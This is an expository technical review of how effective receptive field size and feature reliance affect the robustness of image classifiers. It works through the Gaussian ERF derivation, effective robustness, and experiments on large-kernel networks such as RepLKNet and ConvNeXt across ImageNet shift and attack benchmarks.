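# Effective receptive field and feature reliance as ways to improve neural network robustness

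## Receptive fields, features and the kinds of robustness

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They are highly accurate on new photographs of the same kind, but their accuracy falls, often steeply, when the photographs are noisy or foggy, when drawings replace photographs, or when someone deliberately alters the pixels. Robustness is the ability to classify correctly despite such changes.

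Researchers have tried to improve robustness by changing a network's effective receptive field, which is the part of the image that appreciably affects a given unit. They have also tried to change its feature reliance, which is how much its accuracy depends on one type of cue, such as shape, texture, colour or a band of spatial frequencies. The proposals conflict. Some researchers want a wider field, some want a narrower one, and some would keep the field unchanged and train the network to rely on different cues. Others expect more from a bigger network with larger images and more data.

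### How a vision network combines pixels

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which holds a grid of numbers. To compute one number, or unit, a layer takes a small square window of the previous grid, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. The layer uses the same set of weights, called the kernel, everywhere on the grid. A 3×3 kernel covers nine positions at a time. Between convolutions, the network applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives the right class.

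Stride is the distance between neighbouring windows. A stride of 2 halves the height and width of the grid, so one step on the new grid spans two steps on the old one. A network's depth is its number of layers, and a layer's width is the number of different kernels it applies. Adding layers enlarges the region of the image that can affect a unit, while adding kernels only lets a layer compute more features of the same region.

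A residual network, or ResNet, has skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output so that a signal can bypass the block. ResNet-50, which has fifty layers, is the usual baseline. Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, has no fixed window. For each position, the layer computes a weight for every other position based on the contents of both, then takes the weighted average. A single self-attention layer can therefore carry information from one corner of the image to the opposite one.

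### The theoretical receptive field

The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect it at all. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, give the rule for computing its side length r layer by layer, where k is the kernel size, s the stride, and r(0) = 1:

r(l) = r(l−1) + (k(l) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) × … × s(l−1)

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. A stack of twenty 3×3 layers with stride 1 has a field of 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 pixels. Strides above 1 make the field grow much faster. ResNet-50 begins with a 7×7 convolution of stride 2 (field 7), then a 3×3 pooling step of stride 2 (field 11), and the next 3×3 convolution brings the field to 19. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) reports fields of 49, 143 and 331 pixels for a medical image reconstruction network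 at depth settings of one, two and three. At a setting of four, it reports a field of more than 640 pixels, which is enough to connect every pixel of the image to every other.

Skip connections make receptive field size harder to calculate because signals reach a unit along paths of different lengths. Richter and colleagues therefore compute a smallest and a largest size, using the paths along which the field grows least and most.

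The theoretical receptive field matters somewhat in practice. Richter and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the output of every layer in plain stacks of convolutions trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 images. Accuracy rose from layer to layer until the field became larger than the image, then stopped rising. With skip connections, this pattern was weaker, and layers past that point could still help. But the theoretical field shows only whether a pixel can affect a unit, not how much.

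### The effective receptive field

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed using a derivative to measure how much each input pixel affects an output unit. If y is the unit at the centre of the output grid and x(i,j) is an input pixel, the derivative ∂y/∂x(i,j) measures how much y changes when the pixel changes slightly. To compute it for all pixels at once, researchers set the gradient to 1 at the central output unit and 0 at every other, then run back-propagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in training, down to the image. The effective receptive field (ERF) is the region of the image where the derivative is not negligible. Since the derivative usually depends on the image, researchers average it over many inputs.

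Their main result concerns the shape of this region and can be derived from a simple case. The case is a one-dimensional network with n layers, kernels of size k, stride 1, no nonlinearity and every weight equal to one. The argument carries over to two dimensions because a square kernel of ones is the product of a row and a column. A pixel affects the output through paths that move by one of k possible offsets at each layer, and the sum of a path's n offsets gives the pixel where it ends. Since every weight is one, the gradient at a pixel is the number of paths that end there.

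For kernels of size 2, these path counts are the binomial coefficients, which are 1, 2, 1 after two layers and 1, 3, 3, 1 after three. Twenty layers with kernels of size 3 give about 3.5 billion paths, of which about 377 million end at the central pixel and exactly one ends at each edge pixel. The edge pixels therefore have almost no effect, even though they lie inside the theoretical receptive field.

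Now divide the counts by the total number of paths. They become the probabilities that n independent random offsets add up to a given position, as with the total of n dice. The variance of such a sum is n times the variance of one offset, and by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian, the bell curve, as n grows. An offset that takes k neighbouring values with equal probability has variance (k² − 1)/12. The standard deviation of the ERF is therefore

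√( n (k² − 1) / 12 )

The width of the effective receptive field (ERF) grows in proportion to kernel size but only with the square root of depth, so doubling it by adding layers requires four times as many layers. The theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to depth, so the ERF's share of its width shrinks as 1/√n in a network of n layers.

| Stack (stride 1, equal weights) | Theoretical field, pixels | Standard deviation of the ERF, pixels |
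|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 3×3 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 10 layers of 3×3 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 20 layers of 3×3 | 41 | 3.7 |
| 40 layers of 3×3 | 81 | 5.2 |
| 120 layers of 3×3 | 241 | 8.9 |
| 1 layer of 31×31 | 31 | 8.9 |

A 3×3 layer adds a variance of 2/3 to the effective receptive field and a 31×31 layer adds 80, so one large layer spreads the field as far as 120 small ones. This calculation motivates networks with very large kernels. The two fields have the same standard deviation but different shapes. The single large layer gives a flat field that ends abruptly 15 pixels from the centre, while the 120 small layers give a bell curve with faint tails that extend 120 pixels.

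In real networks, unlike in the idealisation, the weights are unequal and many are negative. Luo and colleagues show that the same argument applies to the variance of the gradient when the weights are random with mean zero, as at the start of training. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of that variance, so the bell curve is wider by a factor of √2 but grows with kernel size and depth in the same way. For ReLU layers, the analysis also assumes that the on-off pattern is independent of the weights, and for sigmoid and tanh functions it covers only the small weights of an untrained network. Simulated networks followed the square-root law fairly well. On logarithmic axes, the ERF grew with depth at a slope of 0.56, against a predicted 0.5, and its share of the theoretical field fell at a slope of −0.43.

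The formula's larger omission is training. It describes a network's ERF at initialization, which training then changes. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with a theoretical field of 505 pixels to label every part of street scenes, and the diameter of its ERF grew from about 100 pixels to about 150. A second ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, more than twice the width of the image. Its ERF also grew during training but still did not fill the 32×32 frame.

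Skip connections make the ERF smaller, because many of the paths pass through only a few convolutions. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) averages the lengths of the paths through a network, weighting each by the gradient that flows along it. The average was 21.8 layers for ResNet-50 and 15.1 for ResNet-34. Strides and dilated kernels (kernels with gaps between their weights) enlarge the ERF considerably. When Luo and colleagues replaced three layers of a fifteen-layer stack with either strided or dilated layers, the ERF grew visibly.

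Published ERF sizes also depend on the cut-off used to define the ERF's edge. The formula above uses one standard deviation as the radius. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues counted every pixel above about 4.6% of the central value, and *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025) counts every pixel above 1% of the largest gradient. On a perfect bell curve, those two cut-offs lie at roughly 2.5 and 3 standard deviations. Under these three conventions, the twenty-layer stack in the table would have an ERF about 7, 18 or 22 pixels across, so sizes from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

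A wide ERF lets a network use large cues but does not force it to. A unit that responds to half the image may still get its value from fur texture or the colour of the grass. Feature reliance therefore needs its own measures, such as shape bias, which is the share of correct answers that follow an object's shape when shape and texture conflict.

### Attacks, corruptions and natural shift

Papers on robustness report results on four kinds of test, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

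In a norm-bounded attack, an adversary who knows the network adds a small change δ to the whole image to cause a wrong answer, and a norm limits the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each pixel value, so a limit of 4/255 allows a change of up to four of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm caps the square root of the summed squared changes. The usual method is projected gradient descent, in which the attacker repeatedly computes how the network's error depends on each pixel, takes a small step that increases the error, and cuts the change back to the permitted size. This search can miss harmful changes, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that no change within the limit can alter the prediction.

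Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step of training, the attack runs against the current network, and the network then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. Formally, training seeks the weights that minimise the largest error an allowed δ can cause. The method lowers accuracy on unaltered test images, known as clean accuracy. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020), an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet photographs from 200 classes, while one trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 misclassified 25.1%.

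In a patch attack, the attacker can set the pixels in one small region to any values but cannot change the rest of the image. A physical example is a printed sticker placed next to an object. A norm-bounded perturbation can slightly change the activation of every unit, whereas a patch affects only the units whose receptive fields overlap it, but can change their activations greatly. The best receptive field may therefore differ between the two attacks.

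In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. ImageNet-C measures a network's average performance on corruptions chosen independently of that network, whereas an adversarial attack measures the worst case for a particular network. The score for each kind of corruption is the network's total error over the five severities, divided by the total error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 scores as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The rules discourage training on the test corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure performance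 on corruptions that were not in the training data.

Natural distribution shift uses unmodified pictures that differ from the training photographs. Three test sets recur in this literature:

- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 classified them wrongly. The filter was severe: of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 test and 80 entered the final set. People classify about 90% of the images correctly. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, managed about 2%.
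- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects in 200 classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues misclassified 63.9% of them.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected them through image searches and removed the wrong ones by hand. AlexNet classified 12% correctly.

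ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test feature reliance most directly because they remove or replace natural texture, and ImageNet-Sketch also removes colour. ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, so ResNet-50 is a poor baseline on that set.

### Accuracy under shift and effective robustness

A new design that scores higher than ResNet-50 on one of these sets may be more robust, or it may just classify all images better. Early results on ImageNet-C show why the two are hard to tell apart. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much error the corruptions added to each network's clean error, they found no improvement.

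In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and plotted accuracy under distribution shift against clean accuracy. With suitably rescaled axes, the points fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet-V2, a fresh test set collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance across 219 models. On CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version of it, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

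Why should this happen? Miller and colleagues offer a simple model. Two classes form two round Gaussian clouds in a space of many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. Its accuracy depends on how well its direction lines up with the line between the cloud centres. The shift shrinks the distance between the centres by a factor α, stretches the spread by a factor γ, and pushes the centres in some random direction. In a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the random push hardly affects any classifier. What remains is common to all of them:

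Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, rescales the axes. With α/γ = 0.7, a clean accuracy of 80% corresponds to 72% under shift, and 90% corresponds to about 82%. A classifier that has found more of the true difference between the classes remains more accurate after the shift than one that has found less.

The derivation also indicates where the trend should fail. If an adversary uses knowledge of the classifier to choose the direction of the push, the push is no longer perpendicular, so clean accuracy does not predict accuracy under attack. If the shift changes the shape of the clouds, the linear trend weakens. For CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, it explained only 44% of the variance, against 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The trend also fails on some real data.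 On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Where a trend does exist, it provides the baseline that a fair comparison needs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fitted the line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models and defined effective robustness as the distance above it:

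effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts from clean accuracy

They give the example of one network with 80% clean accuracy and 75% under shift, and another with 90% and 76%. The second network is more accurate on the shifted set, but the first does better relative to a baseline line with slope 0.7. The line predicts 72% under shift for the first network, which does 3 points better, and 82% for the second, which does about 6 points worse.

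Effective robustness alone can also mislead, since a method can raise it by sharply lowering clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift when a method is applied to a given network, and ask that a useful method improve both. For example, on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but those built on ResNet-50 averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy than the ordinary network. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network with an additional denoising step improved on both measures, scoring 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points above its starting network.

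Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture alone added little robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicted. Among the more accurate models, those that exceeded this prediction on re-collected photographs had mostly trained on far more data, and they exceeded it by about 2 points at best on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-A behaved differently because of how its images were filtered. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, and above that level each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a large gain there can come from a modest gain in ordinary accuracy.

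Success on one kind of test also did not carry over reliably to another. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion that methods developed on artificially damaged images do not help with natural shift. They trained ResNet-50 on heavily distorted images, which cut its ImageNet-R error from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Taori and colleagues confirmed that gain on their own measure, finding an effective robustness of 11.2 points. But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested such distortions on photographs of shop fronts, no method helped much with the shift from North American to French shop fronts.

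## The case for a wider effective receptive field

An ordinary network of 3×3 kernels bases its output mostly on small patches of the image. Noise, blur or a painter's brushwork alters nearly all of those patches but usually preserves the layout of larger parts, such as wheels under a cab. A unit whose effective receptive field covers the whole object can use that layout, and it can also use the visible parts when the rest is hidden.

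Vision transformers gave this intuition its first support. By 2022 many researchers believed that transformers withstand distribution shift better than convolutional networks, and they credited self-attention. Wang, Bai and colleagues questioned this belief in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022). Self-attention connects all parts of an image, using weights that depend on the image. If this global reach explains the robustness, a convolutional network with large enough kernels should get the same benefit.

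### How RepLKNet and ConvNeXt enlarge the kernel

Large kernels had a poor record before 2022. One earlier design lost accuracy with any kernel above 7×7, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.7% to 68.4% when the kernel covered the whole grid. Large kernels also seemed to need much more computation, since a 31×31 kernel has 961 weights and a 3×3 kernel has nine.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, solved both problems in a network called RepLKNet. They reduced the computation by using depth-wise convolution. A layer's input consists of many grids, or channels, and an ordinary convolution combines all of them in every output. A depth-wise convolution applies a separate kernel to each channel and leaves 1×1 layers to mix the channels. The 1×1 layers account for most of the arithmetic, so the size of the depth-wise kernels hardly affects the total. RepLKNet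 has four stages, each working on a coarser grid than the one before. Increasing the kernel size from 3 in every stage to 31, 29, 27 and 13 added 10.4% to the parameters and 18.6% to the arithmetic.

Two further measures made the large kernels trainable:

- Skip connections around each large convolution. In MobileNet V2, a small network that Ding and colleagues used for trials, 13×13 kernels raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5% with skip connections and cut it from 68.7% to 54.0% without them. Their explanation is that a network with skip connections behaves like a collection of networks with different receptive fields, some of them small enough to keep local detail.
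- Re-parameterisation. During training a small kernel, 5×5 in RepLKNet, runs alongside the large one, and the layer adds the two outputs. Convolution is linear, so after training the small kernel's weights can simply go into the centre of the large kernel. With this step MobileNet V2 gained slightly from a move from 9×9 to 13×13. Without it, the same move cost accuracy.

The ERF grew with larger kernels. Ding and colleagues computed gradients on images enlarged to 1024×1024 pixels, took the logarithm of each pixel's contribution, and found the central square that held half of the total. The square was about 180 pixels wide for ResNet-101 and 200 for the much deeper ResNet-152. For RepLKNet it was about 560 pixels with 13×13 kernels and 670 with the 31×31 set. The logarithm gives faint pixels extra weight, so these widths cannot be compared with those in other papers, but the ranking agrees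 with the square-root law for depth.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) built ConvNeXt by changing ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled Swin, a transformer whose attention works within local windows. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.0%, and better training alone accounted for 2.7 points of the gain. Replacing 3×3 depth-wise kernels with 7×7 ones contributed 0.7 points. Kernels of 9×9 and 11×11 gave no further improvement, so ConvNeXt kept 7×7.

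The smallest version, ConvNeXt-T, was also more robust than Swin-T, a transformer of the same size. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 53.2 against 62.0, and its accuracy was 47.2% against 41.3% on ImageNet-R and 33.8% against 29.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. Liu and colleagues used no special robustness training. The comparison supports convolution more than it supports a wider receptive field, because ConvNeXt-T's kernels and Swin-T's windows are both 7×7, so the two networks reach about equally far in one layer.

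### RepLKNet on six test sets

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for wide fields. It compares RepLKNet-31B, the base-sized version with 79 million parameters, with the base and large sizes of the standard vision transformer (ViT) and with Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large ResNets with 3×3 kernels. All the models were trained first on ImageNet-21K, a superset of ImageNet with about 14 million images, and then on ImageNet.

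The six test sets were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-P, ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-P contains short sequences with a slight perturbation that changes from frame to frame. Models are scored on how often their predicted class changes, relative to a baseline. ImageNet-9 contains objects pasted onto other backgrounds. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a good classifier should report low confidence on them.

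| Test | BiT (3×3) | ViT-L | RepLKNet-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 13.2 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 33.8 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-C at the highest severity, accuracy | 39.9 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | 58.3 | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet-P, flip rate (lower is better) | 50.0 | 33.1 | 29.2 |
| ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds, accuracy | 76.6 | 81.7 | 88.2 |

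On ImageNet-O, where the score is the area under the precision-recall curve, RepLKNet-31B reached 78.9 and the base-sized ViT-B reached 68.0.

The BiT column covers two networks, a larger one in the first three rows and a smaller one in the others. The larger one gives the best comparison in the paper because its clean accuracy is 85.4%, close to the 85.2% of RepLKNet-31B. Clean accuracy therefore cannot explain why it scores less than half as much as RepLKNet-31B on ImageNet-A and ten points less on ImageNet-R. Size cannot explain these gaps either, since Liu and colleagues list the larger BiT network at 937 million parameters, nearly twelve times as many as RepLKNet-31B. RepLKNet is clearly ahead in effective robustness, but the two networks differ in their blocks and training as well as in their kernels.

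Some of the other results look less secure. RepLKNet-31B and ViT-L have the same clean accuracy and almost the same accuracy at the highest corruption severity, yet their mCE differs by nine points. Both results could be correct, because mCE includes milder corruptions, but RepLKNet's mCE of 36.5 would also beat the 38.8 that Liu and colleagues report for ConvNeXt-XL, a far larger network with higher clean accuracy. The accuracy figures are probably more reliable. Chen and colleagues also emphasise that RepLKNet loses only 4.1 points on ImageNet-9 when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own, compared with 6.8 for ViT-L. But BiT, which has small kernels, loses only 4.6.

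### Occlusion, noise and the mixing of scales

Chen and colleagues ran several experiments to find out why a wide field would help, and the occlusion tests give the clearest result. They cut each 224×224 image into 196 patches and blacked out between 10% and 90% of the content. In one version, they chose patches at random. In two others, they used DINO, a network that can locate the main object without labels, to black out mostly the object or mostly the background.

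When half the image patches were removed at random, the ordinary convolutional networks had already failed, while RepLKNet and ViT still worked. RepLKNet overtook ViT when very little of the image remained. The gap between them was widest when the object was hidden. With half of the foreground information removed, RepLKNet-31B lost 25.1 points of accuracy and ViT-B lost 44.4. This fits the idea that a wide effective receptive field helps a network recognize an object from scattered parts. It does not explain why RepLKNet beats ViT, whose attention layers already cover the whole image.

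Another test added random noise confined to one band of spatial frequencies at a time. Low frequencies carry slow changes of brightness across the image, and high frequencies carry fine detail. ResNet-50 was most vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise, whereas RepLKNet lost less than 6 points in any band between 0.1π and 0.8π, where π is the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. A network that depends on fine texture should be vulnerable at high frequencies, so the result is consistent with the case for a wider effective receptive field.

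Chen and colleagues then proposed that RepLKNet is robust because it combines local and global information from the start. For each kernel, they averaged the distance of its weights from the centre, counting large weights more. In early layers, the weights were concentrated near the centre in some channels and spread widely in others, while in deep layers they were spread widely in most channels. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in strong transformers. The pattern also fits the network's design, since Ding and colleagues put a small kernel inside each large one.

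This explanation of robustness is still a conjecture, though, because Chen and colleagues did not remove the mixture of scales and measure the effect. Their own comparison with ConvNeXt also counts against it. ConvNeXt is at least as robust, even though its 7×7 kernels span only 28 pixels of the image in the first stage, compared with about 124 for a 31×31 kernel.

| Network | Kernel | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
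|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 7×7 | 85.8 | 33.9 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| RepLKNet-31B | 31×31 | 85.2 | 29.4 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 7×7 | 86.6 | 38.7 | 47.6 | 56.5 |
| RepLKNet-31L | 31×31 | 86.6 | 39.6 | 49.1 | 52.6 |

ConvNeXt-B is slightly more accurate than RepLKNet-31B on clean images and beats it on all three shifted sets. The large versions are equally accurate on clean images, and each does better on some of the shifted sets. RepLKNet-31L takes 384×384 inputs, which may help it on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Chen and colleagues attribute its weaker result on ImageNet-C to this input size, since ImageNet-C images are 224×224. These four rows give no evidence that 31×31 kernels are more robust than 7×7 ones.

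### Replacing 31×31 kernels with 3×3

To isolate the effect of kernel size, Chen and colleagues replaced every large kernel in RepLKNet-31B with a 3×3 kernel and trained the resulting model, RepLKNet-3B, with the same data augmentation and schedule.

| Test | 31×31 | 3×3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 29.4 | 14.6 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet-C, accuracy | 49.2 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 43.9 | 32.9 | 38.0 |
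| ImageNet-O, area under the curve | 78.9 | 51.6 | 68.0 |
| Points lost with half the foreground hidden | 25.1 | 61.8 | 44.4 |
| Points lost to noise at 0.7π | 5.0 | 10.6 | 6.6 |

These effects are large. With 3×3 kernels, the network drops from above ViT-B to below it on every line. If the two versions were otherwise alike, this would be strong evidence that kernel size affects robustness.

However, Chen and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy of the 3×3 network, which is needed to calculate effective robustness. The nearest substitute comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained both versions on ImageNet alone for 120 epochs (passes through the training set) and got 82.1% with 3×3 kernels and 83.1% with the large set. If the gap in Chen and colleagues' networks is also about one point, it should account for losses of roughly 5 to 7 points on ImageNet-A and 2 on ImageNet-R, judging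 by how shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy across ConvNeXt sizes. The observed losses are 15 and 11 points, so most of the effect would remain.

The comparison may be less favourable to large kernels, because RepLKNet-31B had trained on ImageNet-21K and it is unclear whether RepLKNet-3B had. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that they lacked the computing power to run their kernel-size ablations on ImageNet-21K and used ImageNet instead, though they may mean only the ConvNeXt series described below. If RepLKNet-3B was also trained only on ImageNet, it had both smaller kernels and far fewer training images than RepLKNet-31B. Its clean accuracy would then probably be near 82%, three points below RepLKNet-31B's. By the same rough calculation, that gap would explain all of the loss on ImageNet-A and about two-thirds of the loss on ImageNet-R.

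### ConvNeXt-Tiny from 3×3 to 51×51

The ConvNeXt series is smaller in scale but easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet five times, for 120 epochs each, changing only the kernel size.

| Kernel | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4 | 5.20 | 28.87 |
| 7×7 | 80.7 | 7.76 | 29.86 |
| 13×13 | 81.3 | 9.89 | 30.97 |
| 31×31 | 81.4 | 10.20 | 31.34 |
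| 51×51 | 81.6 | 10.71 | 31.77 |

Each increase in kernel size improved results on every measure, and accuracy on ImageNet-A doubled. Increases up to 13×13 accounted for 86% of the total gain in clean accuracy, 85% on ImageNet-A and 72% on ImageNet-R.

The network's geometry makes a plateau likely. With a 224-pixel image, the four stages of ConvNeXt-T work on grids 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide, and half of its blocks belong to the 14×14 stage. A 13×13 kernel at the centre of that grid already covers nearly all of it. In kernels larger than 27×27, the outermost weights always fall outside the grid. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), a follow-up on large-kernel network design, reaches a related conclusion about accuracy and recommends small kernels for any blocks added after the first nine 13×13 blocks, because those nine may already provide enough receptive field.

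Clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points over the series, so shifted accuracy should have risen even if larger kernels had no special effect on robustness. One way to check for such an effect is to compare how much shifted accuracy rises per unit of clean accuracy, with both on the Φ⁻¹ scale, where Miller and colleagues found a linear relationship. From 3×3 to 51×51 kernels, this slope is about 4.8 on ImageNet-A and 1.0 on ImageNet-R. Two comparisons keep the kernels at 7×7 and change only the model size. The slopes are 3.5 and 1.5 from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L in the results of Chen and colleagues, and 5.4 and 1.5 from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B in those of Liu and colleagues.

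For the same gain in clean accuracy, widening the kernel improved robustness about as much as enlarging the network did, though it did rather worse on ImageNet-R. The series shows no clear sign of an extra benefit from the wider kernel. The slopes cannot exclude a small one, because they come from pairs of networks and single training runs, and the networks differ in their training data.

Chen and colleagues point to the upper end of the range, where enlarging the kernel from 13×13 to 51×51 added only 0.3 points of clean accuracy but about 0.8 points on each shifted set. The larger gain on shifted data would be the best evidence for very large kernels if it held up, but the differences are small, and Liu and colleagues found that clean accuracy alone varied by around 0.1 points between training runs with different random seeds.

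The absolute scores are also hard to compare between papers. For the same ConvNeXt-T with 7×7 kernels, Liu and colleagues report 24.2% on ImageNet-A and Chen and colleagues report 7.76%. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 epochs instead of 120, which accounts for some of the gap, and the two groups may also have scored the 200-class sets differently. Changing the kernel size affected the ImageNet-A score by less than the gap between the two papers.

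### Attacks on undefended networks

Chen and colleagues also claim that large kernels resist adversarial attack. None of their networks had adversarial training, and the attacks were mild or hard to compare.

The first attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full permitted size in the direction that increases the error. At a limit of 0.3, RepLKNet still had 35.7% accuracy, while ViT and ResNet-50 had almost none. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit lets every pixel change by 76 of the 255 brightness steps. Even if the limit applies to normalised pixel values, it allows about 17 steps, where 4 is a common test. An undefended network that classifies a third of such images correctly probably does so because the single step missed the changes that would fool it, not because the network is robust.

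Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, is a better test, and RepLKNet did better on it than ViT and ResNet-50. But Chen and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to between 0.002 and 0.008, or at most about 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and they used five steps when they varied the limit. The result shows only that RepLKNet resists small perturbations found by a short search.

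The third attack, TAIG, used images altered on one network to attack another. The convolutional networks faced images made on ViT-B, and the transformers faced images made on RepLKNet-31B. At the lowest limit, the attack succeeded 39.2% of the time on RepLKNet, 47.7% on ResNet-50 and 62.3% on ViT-B. Because the two groups faced different images, ViT-B's figure may reflect how well RepLKNet's adversarial images transfer rather than how fragile ViT-B is. The comparison between RepLKNet and ResNet-50 is fairer because both faced images made on ViT-B.

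### Separating the kernel from the rest of the design

Wang and colleagues asked which parts of a transformer's design make it robust, and whether those parts could be used in a convolutional network. They built four ResNet variants with depth-wise convolutions, matched them in computation to DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and trained all the models with the same 300-epoch recipe. Initially, the variants performed as well as DeiT-S on clean images but had much higher error on ImageNet-C and lower accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet pictures with their textures replaced by those of paintings.

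They then made three changes:

- A patchify stem. ResNet begins with overlapping convolutions. A patchify stem instead cuts the image into separate squares, here 16×16 pixels, and turns each into one position on the grid with a single linear step.
- Larger depth-wise kernels, 11×11 in three of the variants and 7×7 in the fourth, where 11×11 made training unstable.
- Fewer activation and normalisation layers. Activation layers apply the nonlinear function, normalisation layers rescale the signals, and each block kept one of each instead of three.

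Every variant with all three changes beat DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so attention is not necessary for this kind of robustness. Larger kernels alone generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, with diminishing returns as kernel size approached 13×13.

Wang and colleagues also trained each variant with every pair of the three changes, so we can work out how much the remaining change, such as the kernels, adds to the final networks. The table gives each change's contribution in points, averaged over the four variants.

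| Change added to the other two | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger kernels | +0.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Patchify stem | −1.6 | +5.3 | −2.9 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers | +0.8 | +0.7 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +1.7 |

Larger kernels improved results on Stylized-ImageNet by 1.3 to 2.4 points in all four variants, more than the variation of up to 0.6 points between repeated runs. Elsewhere they made no consistent difference; on ImageNet-C, for example, two variants improved and two got worse. The patchify stem improved results on both Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C far more, but it lowered clean accuracy, so better ordinary classification cannot explain these gains.

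The patchify stem may leave larger kernels with little to add because it already widens the effective receptive field. It turns the image into a 14×14 grid at the first layer, where even a 3×3 kernel spans 48 pixels. The results without the stem support this explanation, since larger kernels then lowered the mCE by 2.3 points on average and raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

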